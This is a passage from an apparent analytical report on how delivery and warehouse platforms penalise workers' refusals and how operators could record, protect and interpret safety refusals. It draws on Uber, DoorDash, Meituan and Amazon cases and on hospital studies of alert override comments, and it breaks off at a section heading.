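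*Uber reneges on the ‘flexibility’ it gave drivers to win their support* (Hiltzik, 2021) also reports Uber's explanation that refusals made passengers wait longer and prompted them to cancel. Pick-up times in California had risen by 56%, and Uber said that limiting the ride details drivers saw had improved matters in its tests. Hector Castellanos, a driver quoted in *Uber and Lyft Experiment with Labor Practices Amid Driver Shortage* (The Markup, 2021), said that seeing the details had become useless because he now had to accept most rides anyway.

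The episode is weak evidence of how much a penalty changes refusals. Uber's published figures include no refusal rate from before January 2020 or after May 2021. The pandemic began soon after the first change, and The Markup reports that drivers were scarce when Uber made the second. Drivers in 2020 could also set their own fare multiplier, and passengers saw a price range instead of a fixed price. Uber blamed the price ranges for a substantial drop in trip requests.

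The figures also leave out why drivers refused. Low fares probably explain many of the refusals, since drivers could see the fare, but a refusal to drive down a flooded road would count the same way. Uber could describe in detail how refusals affected its customers without knowing how many had prevented an accident.

Uber had left food deliveries out of the May rule, but later that year it tested a similar rule on couriers. According to EntreCourier's *Does Acceptance Rate Matter on Uber Eats?*, Uber told some couriers in a few markets that they would stop seeing delivery details in advance if they had rejected more than five of their last ten offers.

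A platform could test whether its penalty for declining jobs hides refusals over hazards by not counting declines against a randomly chosen group of couriers for a month. It could then compare how often these couriers and the others refuse jobs at addresses where someone later confirms a hazard. Comparing total refusals would not be enough, because the penalty is supposed to reduce those.

### Why the refusal log looks better with a penalty

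Suppose an allocation system issues 1,000 tasks, of which 20 are dangerous. Without a penalty, workers refuse 60% of the dangerous tasks and 5% of the safe ones. With a penalty, they refuse 15% and 1%. These percentages are made up to illustrate what an operator would see.

| | Without a penalty | With a penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous tasks refused, out of 20 | 12 | 3 |
| Safe tasks refused, out of 980 | 49 | about 10 |
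| All refusals | 61 | about 13 |
| Precision | 20% | 23% |
| Recall | 60% | 15% |
| Dangerous tasks carried out | 8 | 17 |

Refusals fall by 79% and precision rises slightly, so the refusal log looks better, as it did in the earlier example of workers who grew cautious. But workers carry out more than twice as many dangerous tasks, assuming the operator doesn't pass refused tasks to someone else.

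The two results can move apart because they depend on different things. If d is the share of dangerous tasks that workers refuse and s is the share of safe ones, then

precision = 20d / (20d + 980s)

dangerous tasks carried out = 20(1 − d)

Precision rises whenever the penalty cuts s by a larger factor than it cuts d. In the example, it cuts s to a fifth and d to a quarter. The number of dangerous tasks carried out doesn't depend on s, so discouraging needless refusals doesn't prevent injuries. Here the penalty prevents 39 needless refusals but leads workers to carry out nine more dangerous tasks, roughly one for every four needless refusals prevented.

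A penalty is most likely to silence workers who are unsure whether a task is dangerous, and some of their doubts will be correct. Many hazards are uncertain when a worker meets them. A picker may think a load is probably too heavy, or a courier may have a bad feeling about a man waiting at the gate. Someone who can see that a bridge is out will refuse to cross it whatever happens to their acceptance rate. If every hazard were that obvious, a penalty might leave d unchanged and so do little harm.

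Workers also differ in how much a penalty hurts them. Lee found that full-time riders who lived on delivery income were the most frustrated by penalties and by losing the choice to decline. A student who works two evenings a week may find it easier to refuse. If so, an operator who maps refusals will see more of them where part-timers work, even if the streets there are no more dangerous.

Refusal logs can be nearly empty for many workers. *Pricing, bundling, and driver behavior in crowdsourced delivery* uses records from Meituan, China's largest food-delivery platform, covering 654,343 offers to 4,955 couriers over eight days in October 2022. Couriers accepted 89.1% of offers, and 30.7% of couriers never declined one. The median courier declined four, while the average works out to about 14, so a minority made most of the refusals. The records don't show whether the couriers who accepted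 everything met no hazards in that period or met some and accepted anyway.

### Injuries that workers don't report

Operators could in principle find the missing hazards in their injury records, but the same fears can keep workers from reporting injuries. DoorDash's access policy warns that couriers "involved in accidents may be subject to deactivation", depending on the circumstances. The company has reason to remove reckless drivers, but a courier who slips off a bicycle on a wet road, with no witnesses, may decide not to report the fall.

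Rewards can have the same effect. If a warehouse pays everyone a bonus after a month without recorded injuries, a worker who reports a sprained wrist costs everyone the bonus. The bonus might make people more careful or make them hide injuries, and the number of recorded injuries would fall in both cases.

A survey gives indirect evidence that workers under tighter control are more willing to work when they shouldn't. Griesbach, Reich and colleagues surveyed 955 US delivery workers for *Algorithmic Control in Platform Food Delivery Work* (2019) and found that the grocery platform Instacart controlled workers' time and activities more strictly than its competitors did. Respondents rated the statement "I would work with fever" from 0 to 100. The average was 47 among those who worked mainly for Instacart and 27 among the rest.

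The gap is too large to be random noise. Dependence on the income probably doesn't explain it, because delivery work was the main income for 58% of one group and 56% of the other. But Instacart workers worked longer hours, and more of them were women. Griesbach and colleagues recruited respondents through Facebook and warn that they don't represent all delivery workers. The question is also about illness rather than injuries or refused tasks, so the result is only suggestive.

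If a penalty suppresses both refusals and injury reports, the two records will seem to confirm each other. If the earlier example had ten times as many tasks, workers would carry out 80 dangerous tasks without the penalty and 170 with it. If one in five of these tasks injured someone, there would be 16 injuries without the penalty and 34 with it. Suppose workers report 80% of their injuries when they feel safe, and 35% when they fear for their accounts. The operator would then record about 13 injuries without the penalty and 12 with it, although the true number had more than doubled.

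### What penalties are for, and what could replace them

The platforms have a reasonable case for some rule about refusals. Uber argues that when drivers decline requests, passengers wait longer and other drivers travel farther to reach them. Deliveroo makes a similar argument about riders who accept an order, hold it for a long time and then drop it. A rider who collects several orders and keeps only the best one makes things worse for customers, restaurants and other riders. Some refusals also result from accidental acceptances. Walter reports that the accept button on Uber Eats covered at least half the screen, and that a phone in a pocket sometimes accepted orders by itself.

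A penalty on all refusals treats these different problems alike. Late cancellation is mainly a problem of delay, so a platform could penalize riders for each minute they hold an order before dropping it, and stop counting when they report an obstacle. A rider who reports a locked gate at once would then lose nothing. Deliveroo's rule already partly takes this approach, because it mentions orders that riders have held for a long time.

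Better pay can reduce selective acceptance. *Effect of trip attributes on ridehailing driver trip request acceptance* (2024) estimates how much compensation drivers would want for unattractive features of a trip, and suggests positive incentives in place of lockouts and deactivation. Extra pay can compensate for a long drive to the pick-up, but it does not make a collapsing porch safe. When several workers refuse the same job, a platform should therefore find out why before raising the pay.

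DoorDash lets couriers pause offers, and in 2021 Uber advised California drivers to go offline instead of declining or cancelling. This can shorten customers' waits because the software stops sending requests to people who won't take them and may leave them unanswered until they expire. But the operator then has no record of the refusals. If 30 drivers go offline because a road is icing over, the data may show only a shortage of drivers. Asking for an optional reason when someone pauses would preserve some of that information.

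Uber drivers can already decline requests on Trip Radar, where several drivers can ask for the same trip, without lowering their acceptance rate. A refusal there hardly affects the passenger if another driver wants the trip. The system works less well late at night in a suburb with one driver nearby.

DoorDash also has a tool that could help couriers avoid a hazardous location, but gives it out as a reward. Selected couriers in the second-highest tier can stop offers from one store for two weeks, and those in the top tier can stop offers from up to three. Because acceptance rate helps determine the tier, a courier who often refuses orders from a restaurant with a dangerous loading area is less likely to qualify. DoorDash could let anyone who reports a hazard at a store pause offers from that store while someone checks.

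The most direct remedy is to leave safety refusals out of every rate that affects pay, offers or deactivation, whether workers refuse before or after accepting a task. Some workers would call unattractive jobs unsafe, but the exemption could still be worthwhile. Suppose that in the earlier example it raised refusals of dangerous tasks from 15% to 50%, and abuse doubled refusals of safe tasks from 1% to 2%. Workers would then refuse about 30 of every 1,000 tasks, and 10 of those refusals would be informative because the tasks were dangerous. Compared with the strict penalty, customers would face 17 more refusals, and workers would carry out 7 fewer dangerous tasks.

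Uber has accepted the principle for cancellations but warns that misuse may affect the driver's cancellation rate. Applying the same rule to declined requests would require similar checks, but a false claim would do less harm because the passenger hasn't yet been waiting for that driver.

### Amazon's scores for labour organising

Even without a penalty for refusing, workers may keep their reasons to themselves if they don't know who will read them. A labour case in British Columbia between Amazon and the Canadian union Unifor made internal Amazon documents public in 2026, and these give workers reason for concern. The Logic (2026) reported in June that Amazon watches for possible union activity partly by tracking negative messages on its employee feedback platform.

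The documents describe a tool called Atlas, which scores each site between 100 and 900. A lower score means a higher risk of union activity, according to Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026). Sites also fall into five tiers. Two UK warehouses and 14 sites in the US and Canada were in the first tier, which is for "imminent" worker action. *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses* (Breese, 2026) reports that Amazon's model draws on "hundreds of data points".

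*Amazon's Organizing Map* (Press, 2026) describes a spreadsheet, based on 2024 data, that lists workers' complaints at each site and puts safety complaints next to signs of organising. At a warehouse in Rock Tavern, New York, the complaints included shortages of "harnesses, scanners & batteries". At one in Pontiac, Michigan, Amazon recorded safety problems together with an attempt to sign up union members. At another in Riverside, California, workers objected to the rates at which they had to stow and pick items.

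Amazon denies that it uses Atlas to counter union activity. A spokesperson told openDemocracy that the tool covers "site/building level activity only" and that the company doesn't track individual employees' opinions or union membership. Amazon says Atlas helps it see where employees need more support and deal with the issues they raise.

A list of complaints about a harness shortage could well get someone to order more. But when the same list feeds a labour-risk score, a site manager can improve the score either by fixing the shortage or by discouraging workers from mentioning it. Keeping the score at site level doesn't remove the incentive to discourage complaints, and it offers little anonymity if only one crew at the site uses harnesses.

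Workers also have reason to be wary of friendly questions. Press recounts that in 2024 Amazon sent a Rapid Response Team to its warehouse in Delta, British Columbia, where Unifor was organising. Employees who were away from work received calls described as "wellness checks". The provincial labour board later found that the union campaign was one reason Amazon sent the team, and that the calls were meant to tell employees about the organising drive. Amazon said the team was there to identify and address workplace concerns. After such a call, an employee might hesitate to answer a manager who asks why they won't lift something.

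These reports don't mention task refusals among the data Amazon collects, and they don't measure whether workers now speak up less. Comments on Amazon's feedback system were mostly negative in every region over three months, which shows that many employees were still willing to complain. But they wrote those comments before the documents became public. A worker who has since read about Atlas can reasonably expect that a written safety objection might end up in a file about unions.

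### Who should see refusal records

An operator who wants workers to give honest reasons for refusing has to restrict who can read those reasons and what readers can do with them. The supervisor or dispatcher on duty needs to know the task, the place and the hazard immediately, and usually the worker's name, because the worker may need help. They don't need the worker's earlier refusals. A safety reviewer needs the full record to ask follow-up questions. Engineers who correct the software need to know what was wrong with the instruction and under what conditions, but they normally don't need names.

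The people and software that set pay, rank workers, allocate shifts, discipline staff or close accounts should not have access to workers' reasons for refusing or to the number of safety refusals. The same applies to anyone who assesses the risk of union activity. If several workers refuse to work on the same broken conveyor, the record should go to whoever can repair it, even if the workers belong to a union. A safety reviewer can determine separately whether a refusal is part of an organised campaign for higher pay, without sending the file to labour relations.

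The operator needs more than a written promise, because connecting two databases is easy and workers can't see it happen. It should store the records separately, block access for other departments and log everyone who opens a file. Workers' representatives could inspect the log without reading the workers' reasons. The operator can also delete names once a case is closed and keep the information about the hazard.

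Totals can also reveal who refused. If a report lists one refusal over a faulty forklift on a night shift of four people, everyone on that shift knows who made it. Routine reports could leave out figures for groups of fewer than, say, ten workers. Someone would still have to take the forklift out of service straight away, but they could do that without a report showing which shift complained.

An allocation system can misuse refusal records without any manager intending it. Software that learns which workers refuse heavy loads may start sending those loads to workers who never refuse. Those workers may be the ones who most need the job. Refusals would then fall, but the loads would be as heavy as before. To prevent this, designers should have the software use refusals to assess tasks and places, and exclude each worker's refusal history when it assigns work. The software should record a worker's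 own limits, such as an injured shoulder, in a separate setting that the worker agrees to.

These restrictions make it harder to catch someone who repeatedly lies about hazards. The safety reviewer can still investigate a suspicious claim, for instance by checking whether a gate reported as locked was open, and refer the case if the evidence is clear. A high number of refusals shouldn't be enough for a referral, because the worker may have the most dangerous route. Legal bans on retaliation offer some protection, but usually only after retaliation has harmed the worker. Workers therefore need to know who will read their reasons for refusing before the app or the supervisor asks for them.

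## Detecting and recording refusals

An operator has to notice a refusal before asking the worker the reason for it. Stated refusals are the easiest to notice, but they arrive in different ways. A courier taps "decline", a driver texts the dispatcher, and a picker tells the nearest supervisor. The software records only the tap automatically, so the dispatcher needs a quick way to log a text or call as a refusal of a particular stop. A supervisor who edits the staffing plan needs a box to tick when a worker asked for the change.

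The system should log a worker's objection even if the worker gives in. Suppose a driver reports that a road is flooding, is told to carry on, and completes the stop. Strictly, the driver didn't refuse, but the road was still flooding and the next driver may not get through.

### What Amazon's warehouse workers do without saying so

Silent refusals are harder to find. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) describe several from two years of research on Amazon warehouses. They followed three online communities of workers and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 US states.

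One interviewee said that when the software gave pickers a path with items too far apart to keep up their speed, they logged out of the scanner and waited five minutes. The software detected that nobody was working on the path and assigned it to someone else. The pickers then logged back in and probably got a better path.

The data would show a log-off, a reassigned path and a log-in, but no refusal. The next picker gets the path as a re-offer, meaning a refused task that the system sends to another worker, but isn't told that anyone has turned it down. The pickers who logged off wanted a better rate, and the paths they avoided may have been safe. But a picker avoiding an aisle with a leaking drum could do the same thing and leave the same record.

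Workers can also skip part of an instruction while the scanner records that they followed it. One interviewee printed the barcodes for items and shelves and scanned them all in one spot to avoid walking to each shelf. Another, with ten copies of a book to put away, scanned one copy and the shelf ten times, then shelved the pile. An operator could detect the first trick by looking for scans of distant shelves a few seconds apart. The interviewee who used it said pickers otherwise had to repeat the same trips back and forth to follow the computer's instructions. If so, the skipped walking is an error signal about the route, even though nobody was in danger.

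The opposite mistake also happens. Interviewees told Cheon and Erickson that scanners sometimes logged them out unprompted, and one worker appeared to have been on break for an hour while she was working. Amazon's system counts a gap of more than a few minutes between scans as "time off task", and the worker then has to explain it to a manager. Because they could get a warning, they may give the explanation most likely to satisfy the manager, even if the real reason for the gap was a leaning pallet.

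Some jobs, such as restocking stations or bringing empty containers to pickers, produce no scans. If someone doing one of these jobs avoids a wet ramp, the software has no data from which to infer that, and only a person on the floor could notice.

The study shows which kinds of silent refusal occur, but not how common they are. The researchers could not observe work inside the warehouses, and people who discuss their jobs in online communities may know more tricks than their colleagues do.

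### Time-outs, log-offs and detours

A single time-out or log-off is very weak evidence of a hazard, so an operator has to compare many of them. Suppose couriers normally log off within two minutes of an offer 1% of the time, but 5% of the time when the offer is from one particular restaurant. About four in five of the log-offs there probably have something to do with the restaurant or its opening hours, although nobody can tell which ones. The table lists other possible explanations for each kind of trace, and what would make a hazard more likely.

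| Trace | Other explanations | What would point to a hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An offer times out | Phone in a pocket, weak signal | Other couriers let offers from the same place expire |
| The worker logs off after an offer | End of shift, a break, a scanner fault | Log-offs cluster around one aisle or address |
| The courier cancels after accepting | Long wait, a better offer | The courier cancels at the customer's door or close to it |
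| The driver leaves the route | Roadworks, a second delivery, GPS error | Several drivers avoid the same street in similar weather |
| Scans come too fast or in an odd order | The worker wants a higher rate | The skipped steps involve the same shelf or heavy item |

According to *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge data set*, participants in the routing competition mentioned earlier had to build models that would propose routes reflecting the "tacit knowledge of seasoned drivers". Detours can reflect this knowledge too, and they are more informative when drivers make them independently. If ten drivers leave the planned route at the same junction on different days, they may know that the next street is too narrow for a van, or they may just like the café around the corner. Software can produce a shortlist of such places, but someone then has to ask a few of the drivers why they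 left the route.

Location data also become less reliable when couriers know who is watching. Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 couriers and 23 customers of Chinese food-delivery platforms for *When Data Becomes Judgment*. Customers often took a stopped dot on the map as a sign of laziness, and an indirect route as a sign that the courier was delivering someone else's order first. Sometimes they were right, as one courier admitted, but a blocked road or a lost signal looks the same on the customer's phone.

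Couriers responded by making their movements look normal. One avoided shortcuts through areas without a signal because the courier would vanish from the customer's map. Another said couriers who had been stationary for a long time might "move a bit" to avoid a complaint. So a courier who stops because a dog is loose in the yard may ride up and down the street while deciding what to do, and the track would look like progress. Meng and colleagues didn't measure how often couriers do this, but the practice makes a normal-looking track poor evidence that nothing was wrong.

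The record of an inferred refusal should keep it labelled as inferred and include the trace that led to it. If the software records "courier refused because of ice" after detecting a detour on a cold day, a reviewer may mistake an inference for something the courier said.

### Counting every offer

An operator needs to store every offer, including those that workers accepted, to know what share they refused. Eighteen refusals at a loading bay could be many or few, depending on how many tasks workers were offered there. Where the software gives instructions without offering a choice, as in most warehouses, each instruction counts as an offer.

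UCLA Anderson Review's *Grocery Delivery* describes how Masorgo, Dobrzykowski, Tang and Fugate analysed nearly 2 million tasks from a large US retailer's platform between February and April 2022. They measured how long each task waited in the app before a driver accepted it. Drivers took longer to accept tasks in the evening, and extra pay sped them up less then. Possible explanations include tiredness, family dinners and concerns about safety after dark, but waiting times alone don't show which applied.

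The researchers could not separate these explanations well, partly because they had data only on completed tasks. A task may have waited 20 minutes because few drivers were online, or because thirty drivers looked at it and decided against it. A delivery that nobody ever took because the street was so badly lit would be missing from the data. Software trained on such records would also lack information about these refusals.

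The Meituan records, by contrast, include every offer with its coordinates and timestamps, so anyone can calculate how often couriers refuse orders from a particular building. But they leave out pay, so *Pricing, bundling, and driver behavior in crowdsourced delivery* estimates it from distance and the number of orders offered to the courier at once. Without the actual pay, it is hard to tell whether couriers are refusing because of the building or just the fee.

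An operator also has to keep a record of refusals after the task is done. *Data-Driven Optimization for Meal Delivery* (Auad, Lagos and Lagos, 2025) describes a dispatch model, designed for Meituan's data, that keeps a list of the active orders each courier has rejected. A rejection disappears from the list once someone else delivers the food. This is enough to avoid offering a courier the same order twice, but an operator who wants to know in March which addresses couriers refused in January needs a permanent record.

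Offering a refused task to other workers can inflate the count of refusals. If nine workers in a row refuse to move the same pallet, the log contains nine refusals, but they concern one pallet and possibly one hazard. The operator should count refused tasks as well as refused offers. Nine refusals of one pallet are a strong reason to inspect it, but if the refusals are spread across nine pallets, the operator has reason to inspect the bay.

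### When a refusal rate is unusually high

With a proper count, the operator can check whether a location has more refusals than chance would explain. A common method in quality control is to set a limit three standard deviations above the expected number:

limit = np + 3√(np(1 − p))

Here n is the number of offers and p is the usual share that workers refuse. Suppose workers at a loading bay usually refuse 4% of tasks. In the next 200 offers, the operator should expect 200 × 0.04 = 8 refusals, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 2.8. The limit, three standard deviations above the expected number, is about 16.3. If workers refuse 18 tasks, someone should inspect the bay, because 18 or more refusals would happen by chance only about once in 800 such batches.

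Large companies watch so many locations that this limit would produce frequent false alarms. Any count of 17 or more exceeds the limit, which happens in about 0.3% of batches at an unchanged bay. (This is more than double the textbook figure for three standard deviations, which assumes a symmetrical bell curve, because counts of rare events are lopsided.) A company that checks 5,000 locations a day, with 200 offers at each, would get about 15 false alarms daily.

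Suppose that 20 of those locations each have a new hazard that doubles the refusal rate to 8%. The method would flag about 9 of them, and a safety team would have to investigate 24 alarms to find those 9. Precision would be a little under 40% and recall a little under 45%. If the company raised the alarm threshold to 21 refusals, false alarms would fall to about one every three days, but the method would find only two or three of the 20 hazards.

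Quickly reviewing the refusals behind each alarm is probably better than raising the limit. The calculation treats every offer as a separate decision, so a single exhausted worker who turns down twelve tasks can set off an alarm. If twelve different workers each refuse once, and most of the tasks involve the same forklift, the forklift should be inspected. When the worst likely outcome is a delay, the team can also wait for the next 200 offers.

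Refusals may rise every Friday evening because the bay is busy, in which case the operator should compare each Friday evening with the usual rate for Friday evenings. Hospitals have had the same problem with computer alerts that doctors can override. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an emergency-department alert whose override rate depended on how many patients there were and how ill they were. If a bay has always had a dangerous ramp, its usual 4% already includes the refusals that the ramp causes, so the operator has to compare the bay with similar ones to find the ramp.

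Counting refusals works badly for places with little traffic. A home that gets one delivery a month would take about 17 years to produce 200 offers, though the operator could pool its offers with those for other homes on the same unlit staircase. If a worker gives a specific warning, such as a cracked steel plate at a loading bay, the operator should respond after a single refusal.

### Hospital comments that revealed broken software

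The most detailed evidence that refusals can reveal software faults comes from hospitals. Their record systems show doctors and nurses alerts, such as one recommending a certain drug for a patient. A clinician who overrides an alert can type a comment. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, nobody read these comments to check the software until a student noticed how angry some of them were.

In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) then tested whether the comments could identify faulty alerts systematically. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules triggered at least one alert. The researchers kept the 120 rules with ten or more comments, which had 36,369 comments in total. They drew up to 50 comments at random for each rule, 4,868 in all, and a reviewer compared these with the patients' charts and the logic of the rule.

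The reviewer called a rule "broken" if at least one alert in the sample had appeared when it should not have under the rule's logic. A rule that worked as written but did not account for important information in the patient's chart counted as "not broken, but could be improved". A second reviewer checked the overall finding for each rule, and the two discussed any disagreements.

Of the 120 rules they examined, 62 were broken, 13 could be improved and 45 were not broken. The 75 rules with some malfunction made up 62.5% of those examined and 27% of all active rules. The 27% is a minimum, because nobody examined the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments. But one wrong alert was enough to make a rule "broken", so alerts were wrong far less often than these percentages might suggest.

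Some of the faults were simple. One rule recommended beta blockers, a type of heart drug, for patients already taking one called carvedilol, because the software had put carvedilol in a slightly different class. One clinician responded, "you are stupid". Another rule recommended blood tests for patients on cyclosporine without distinguishing the usual form of the drug from eye drops, which don't require the tests.

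The researchers also asked which comments an overworked team should read first. They ranked the rules in three ways: by the share of alerts that received a comment, by the share of comments containing words or punctuation from a list of frustration signs, and with a classifier trained on 10 hand-labelled comments per rule. The table shows how many malfunctioning rules appeared near the top of each ranking.

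| Ranking | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 30 | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comments per alert | 5 | 8 | 14 | 0.487 |
| Share of "cranky" comments | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0.723 |
| Trained classifier | 9 | 17 | 26 | 0.738 |
| Random order, on average | about 6 | about 12 | about 19 | 0.5 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malfunctioning rule ranks above a randomly chosen working one. Ranking rules by their number of comments did slightly worse than ranking them at random, but the wording of the comments clearly helped identify malfunctioning rules. The classifier barely improved on the word list. The hospital decided against using the classifier and had staff read all the comments every day, with the cranky ones highlighted, since the comments averaged only 25 characters.

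The test somewhat favored the wording. Reviewers identified faulty rules by following up comments, so a faulty rule that nobody complained about could be counted as working. Aaron and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings partly predict which rules a reviewer would investigate. They also built the word list by searching the hospital's own comments, so it may work less well elsewhere.

The failure of the comment count does not necessarily count against the loading-bay method, which compares a bay with its own past. The hospital ranked different rules against each other, and it counted comments, not overrides. Some alerts probably attract comments because clinicians want to explain something about the patient. Similarly, some bays probably have many refusals because the work there is always hard, so an operator who simply inspects the locations with the most refusals may do no better than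 the hospital's first ranking.

### A larger study at two hospital groups

Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, followed this up at Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Between January 2019 and June 2022, alerts appeared about 47 million times at the two sites, and clinicians left 623,270 override comments, on 1.8% of alerts in Boston and 0.9% in Nashville. Clinicians could also click on a smiling, neutral or frowning face and write to the team responsible for the alerts, and they left another 2,639 comments this way.

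The researchers sorted a random sample of 200 comments, half from each channel. In about 19%, the commenter said that the alert should not have appeared, and in 14% that it had gone to the wrong person. Another 22% gave a medical reason for making an exception, and 5% were compliments. The comments contained plenty of useful criticism, but someone had to find it among notes unrelated to the software.

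A single comment can expose an error in an alert's rule. A clinician wrote that a heart-surgery patient had "already received beta blocker", and the team discovered that the rule had left out carvedilol, a beta blocker also missed in the earlier study. After the repair, the alert appeared 97% less often. In another case, someone set an alert to appear for every adult to take a screenshot, and the change went live by mistake. Complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening. The team fixed the alert within four hours, after it had appeared for 2,042 patient encounters.

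Two of the other repairs addressed problems that look more like those an allocation system would have. Staff kept objecting to an alert about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because it did not explain why it had appeared, so the team added the patient's risk factors and test results. The alert appeared as often as before, but clinicians seemed to find it more useful. Doctors at a small hospital kept getting an alert to assign patients to a "primary team", although the hospital had no such teams. Software designed for larger buildings could similarly give workers instructions that require a freight lift in a warehouse without one.

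The Boston team spent about an hour each working day reading override comments, plus another 30 minutes when cases needed closer medical review. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, tested whether a language model could help at Vanderbilt, where clinicians had written 85,886 comments in a year. GPT-4, now an old model, summarised comments on eight alerts, and two doctors wrote their own summaries. Five experts who didn't know which was which rated GPT-4's summaries as more complete (3.4 out of 5 against 2.7) and about as clear, accurate and useful as the doctors'.

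Current models would probably do even better, but a summary of common complaints could leave out the single comment about carvedilol. Before summarising, the software should therefore pick out every comment that names a specific fault someone can check, even if only one worker mentions it.

### Where hospital alerts differ from physical work

In the Boston study, "broken" meant that the software had not followed its own rules. An allocation system can follow its rules and still send someone across an icy yard because no rule mentions ice. This failure is more like the 13 rules that worked as written but left out something important. The information those rules left out was already in the patient's chart, though, whereas the ice may not be recorded in any database.

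This also makes refusals harder to check. The hospital reviewers could see in a patient's chart months later which drugs the patient had been taking. But the ice may be gone by lunchtime, so someone has to inspect or photograph the yard soon after the refusal. If nobody does, the record should say that nobody checked, so that readers don't assume the yard was found safe.

Hospitals could also group the comments more easily. A few hundred fixed rules produced millions of alerts, so complaints about the same fault were attached to the same rule. An allocation system may never give the same instruction twice, so its operator has to group refusals by what the tasks have in common, such as the staircase, the forklift or the type of load, and may not know in advance which of these matters.

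Angry wording is probably also a weaker guide. A courier who has learned that rude messages lead to trouble may write politely, and one working in a second language may not use the words on the list. "The river is over the road" contains no sign of frustration, but a dispatcher should read it before "stupid app!!!". For physical work, it would be better to start with a list of hazards and injuries, then test it against refusals that someone has inspected.

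### What a refusal record should contain

A useful record lets someone who was not there work out what the worker refused and why the software had assigned it. The table shows an example entry for a loading bay.

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction | Take pallet 31 from bay 7 to trailer 12 with a hand truck |
| What the system knew | Listed weight 180 kg, bay marked as open, software version 4.2 |
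| Place | Bay 7, left side of the steel plate |
| Time | Offered at 14:02, refused at 14:03, sixth hour of the shift |
| Equipment | Hand truck 4, no forklift free |
| Weather | Rain, 3 °C, plate wet |
| Reason | "Plate moves when you step on it" |
| Action taken | Supervisor closed bay 7 and sent the pallet through bay 8 |
| People told | Supervisor at 14:05, maintenance at 14:10, worker not yet told of the result |

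The software should fill in as much of this as it can. A courier interviewed by Meng and colleagues wanted the app to record when couriers arrived at and left a restaurant, so they wouldn't have to keep explaining delays. The worker at the loading bay should only have to give the reason and perhaps correct the rest. For instance, the local weather service may report rain when the yard has already frozen.

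The software needs to save the data behind an instruction when it gives the instruction. In one of the Boston cases, an alert warned that patients had low potassium or no recent test. It appeared wrongly when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (the blood cells in the sample had burst) instead of a number. The team could find the cause because the word was still in the patient's record. After the repair, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. A warehouse system that recalculates every few minutes, however, may overwrite the listed weight or the status of the bay before anyone investigates.

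For offered jobs, the record should also include the pay and the expected length of the task. Auad and colleagues assume in their model that couriers reject orders that would keep them working past the time they meant to stop. If the record shows that a courier was due to finish in ten minutes and the job would have taken forty, the reviewer has an obvious explanation other than a hazard. The record should keep the worker's own words separate from any category a reviewer adds later, because the reviewer may misclassify the refusal.

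Recording who was told about a refusal matters because workers often assume someone will read what they write. Rubins and colleagues found override comments such as "please discuss with patient" on alerts about MRI scans for people with metal implants. Neither the MRI technologists nor the radiologists received these comments. A picker who types "brakes gone on truck 4" may likewise believe this takes the truck out of service, when the message has only gone into a database. The app should tell the worker who has received the report, and give a phone number if nobody has.

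Later changes should appear next to the original entry without replacing it. Some Amazon sites edited time records to hide hours, and a worker told Cheon and Erickson that managers could do this very easily. A supervisor may have a good reason to correct a refusal record, for example because the worker named the wrong bay, but a reviewer should be able to see the original entry and who changed it. The worker's name belongs in a restricted part of the record, for the reasons already given.

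### Asking for a reason when the worker has gloves on

The simplest way to ask workers why they refused is to offer reason codes, which are fixed menu options such as "blocked access" or "load too heavy". They take one tap, they are easy to count, and the app can show them in any language. But workers can report only the reasons the designer thought of. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which doctors overrode 742 times out of 1,243. The menu had options such as repeating the measurement or talking to the patient, but none for saying that the alert was wrong. Doctors also added 98 free-text comments, and used some of them to say that it was.

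Many people question the software when a menu lets them. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that many of the reasons clinicians gave for overriding drug interaction warnings were that the alert was inaccurate. A menu for physical work should therefore include "the instruction is wrong" alongside common hazards, and "something else" for any other reason.

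People may also pick whatever closes the menu fastest. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than 4 million overridden alerts in two Saudi hospitals, where staff could choose from eleven reasons. They chose none for 37.7% of the alerts. For another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which may well have been true but doesn't identify anything an engineer could fix. Adding a text box doesn't guarantee an explanation, since staff typed their own text for fewer than 0.5% of the alerts, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

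These people were at a computer, whereas a picker in thick gloves can press a large button or a physical key on the scanner but can hardly type a sentence without taking the gloves off. A courier shouldn't be reading a menu or typing while cycling. If the app requires a reason before it releases couriers from an order, they may look at the screen in traffic.

Voice input avoids both problems and lets the worker describe a hazard that nobody anticipated. It probably works worst in hazardous places, such as next to a running conveyor or in strong wind. A transcription that turns "no brakes" into "new brakes" is worse than none, so the operator should keep the recording long enough for someone to check it. Workers may also not want others to hear the reason. For example, a courier who is leaving because the customer frightened them can't safely say so at the customer's door.

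A sensible system would record the refusal first and ask for the reason later. The worker presses one large button, or says one agreed word, to report that they can't do the task safely. The software records the place, time and instruction, stops asking them to continue and alerts the person on duty. Once the worker has stopped somewhere safe or taken off their gloves, the app asks for the reason, which they can give by menu, typing or speaking. If they haven't answered by the end of the shift, someone can call them.

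The call is important because a button press alone shows little about why the worker refused. At the hospitals, frowning faces that clinicians clicked without adding a comment were useless, because the team couldn't tell whether the alert was at fault or the clinician just disliked the record system. A press at a known loading bay is somewhat more informative, because the supervisor can go there and look. But the supervisor may check the floor when the problem is the load, and find nothing wrong.

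## Telling danger apart from pay, preference, prejudice and protest

A worker may refuse a job because they don't want it, because the load is heavier than its label says, or because they have a bad shoulder. A supervisor who checks the floor and finds nothing wrong may assume the first cause, but the other two are also possible, and each needs a different fix. The operator therefore has to sort refusals by cause, often with only a few words from the worker to go on.

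### Seven causes of refusal

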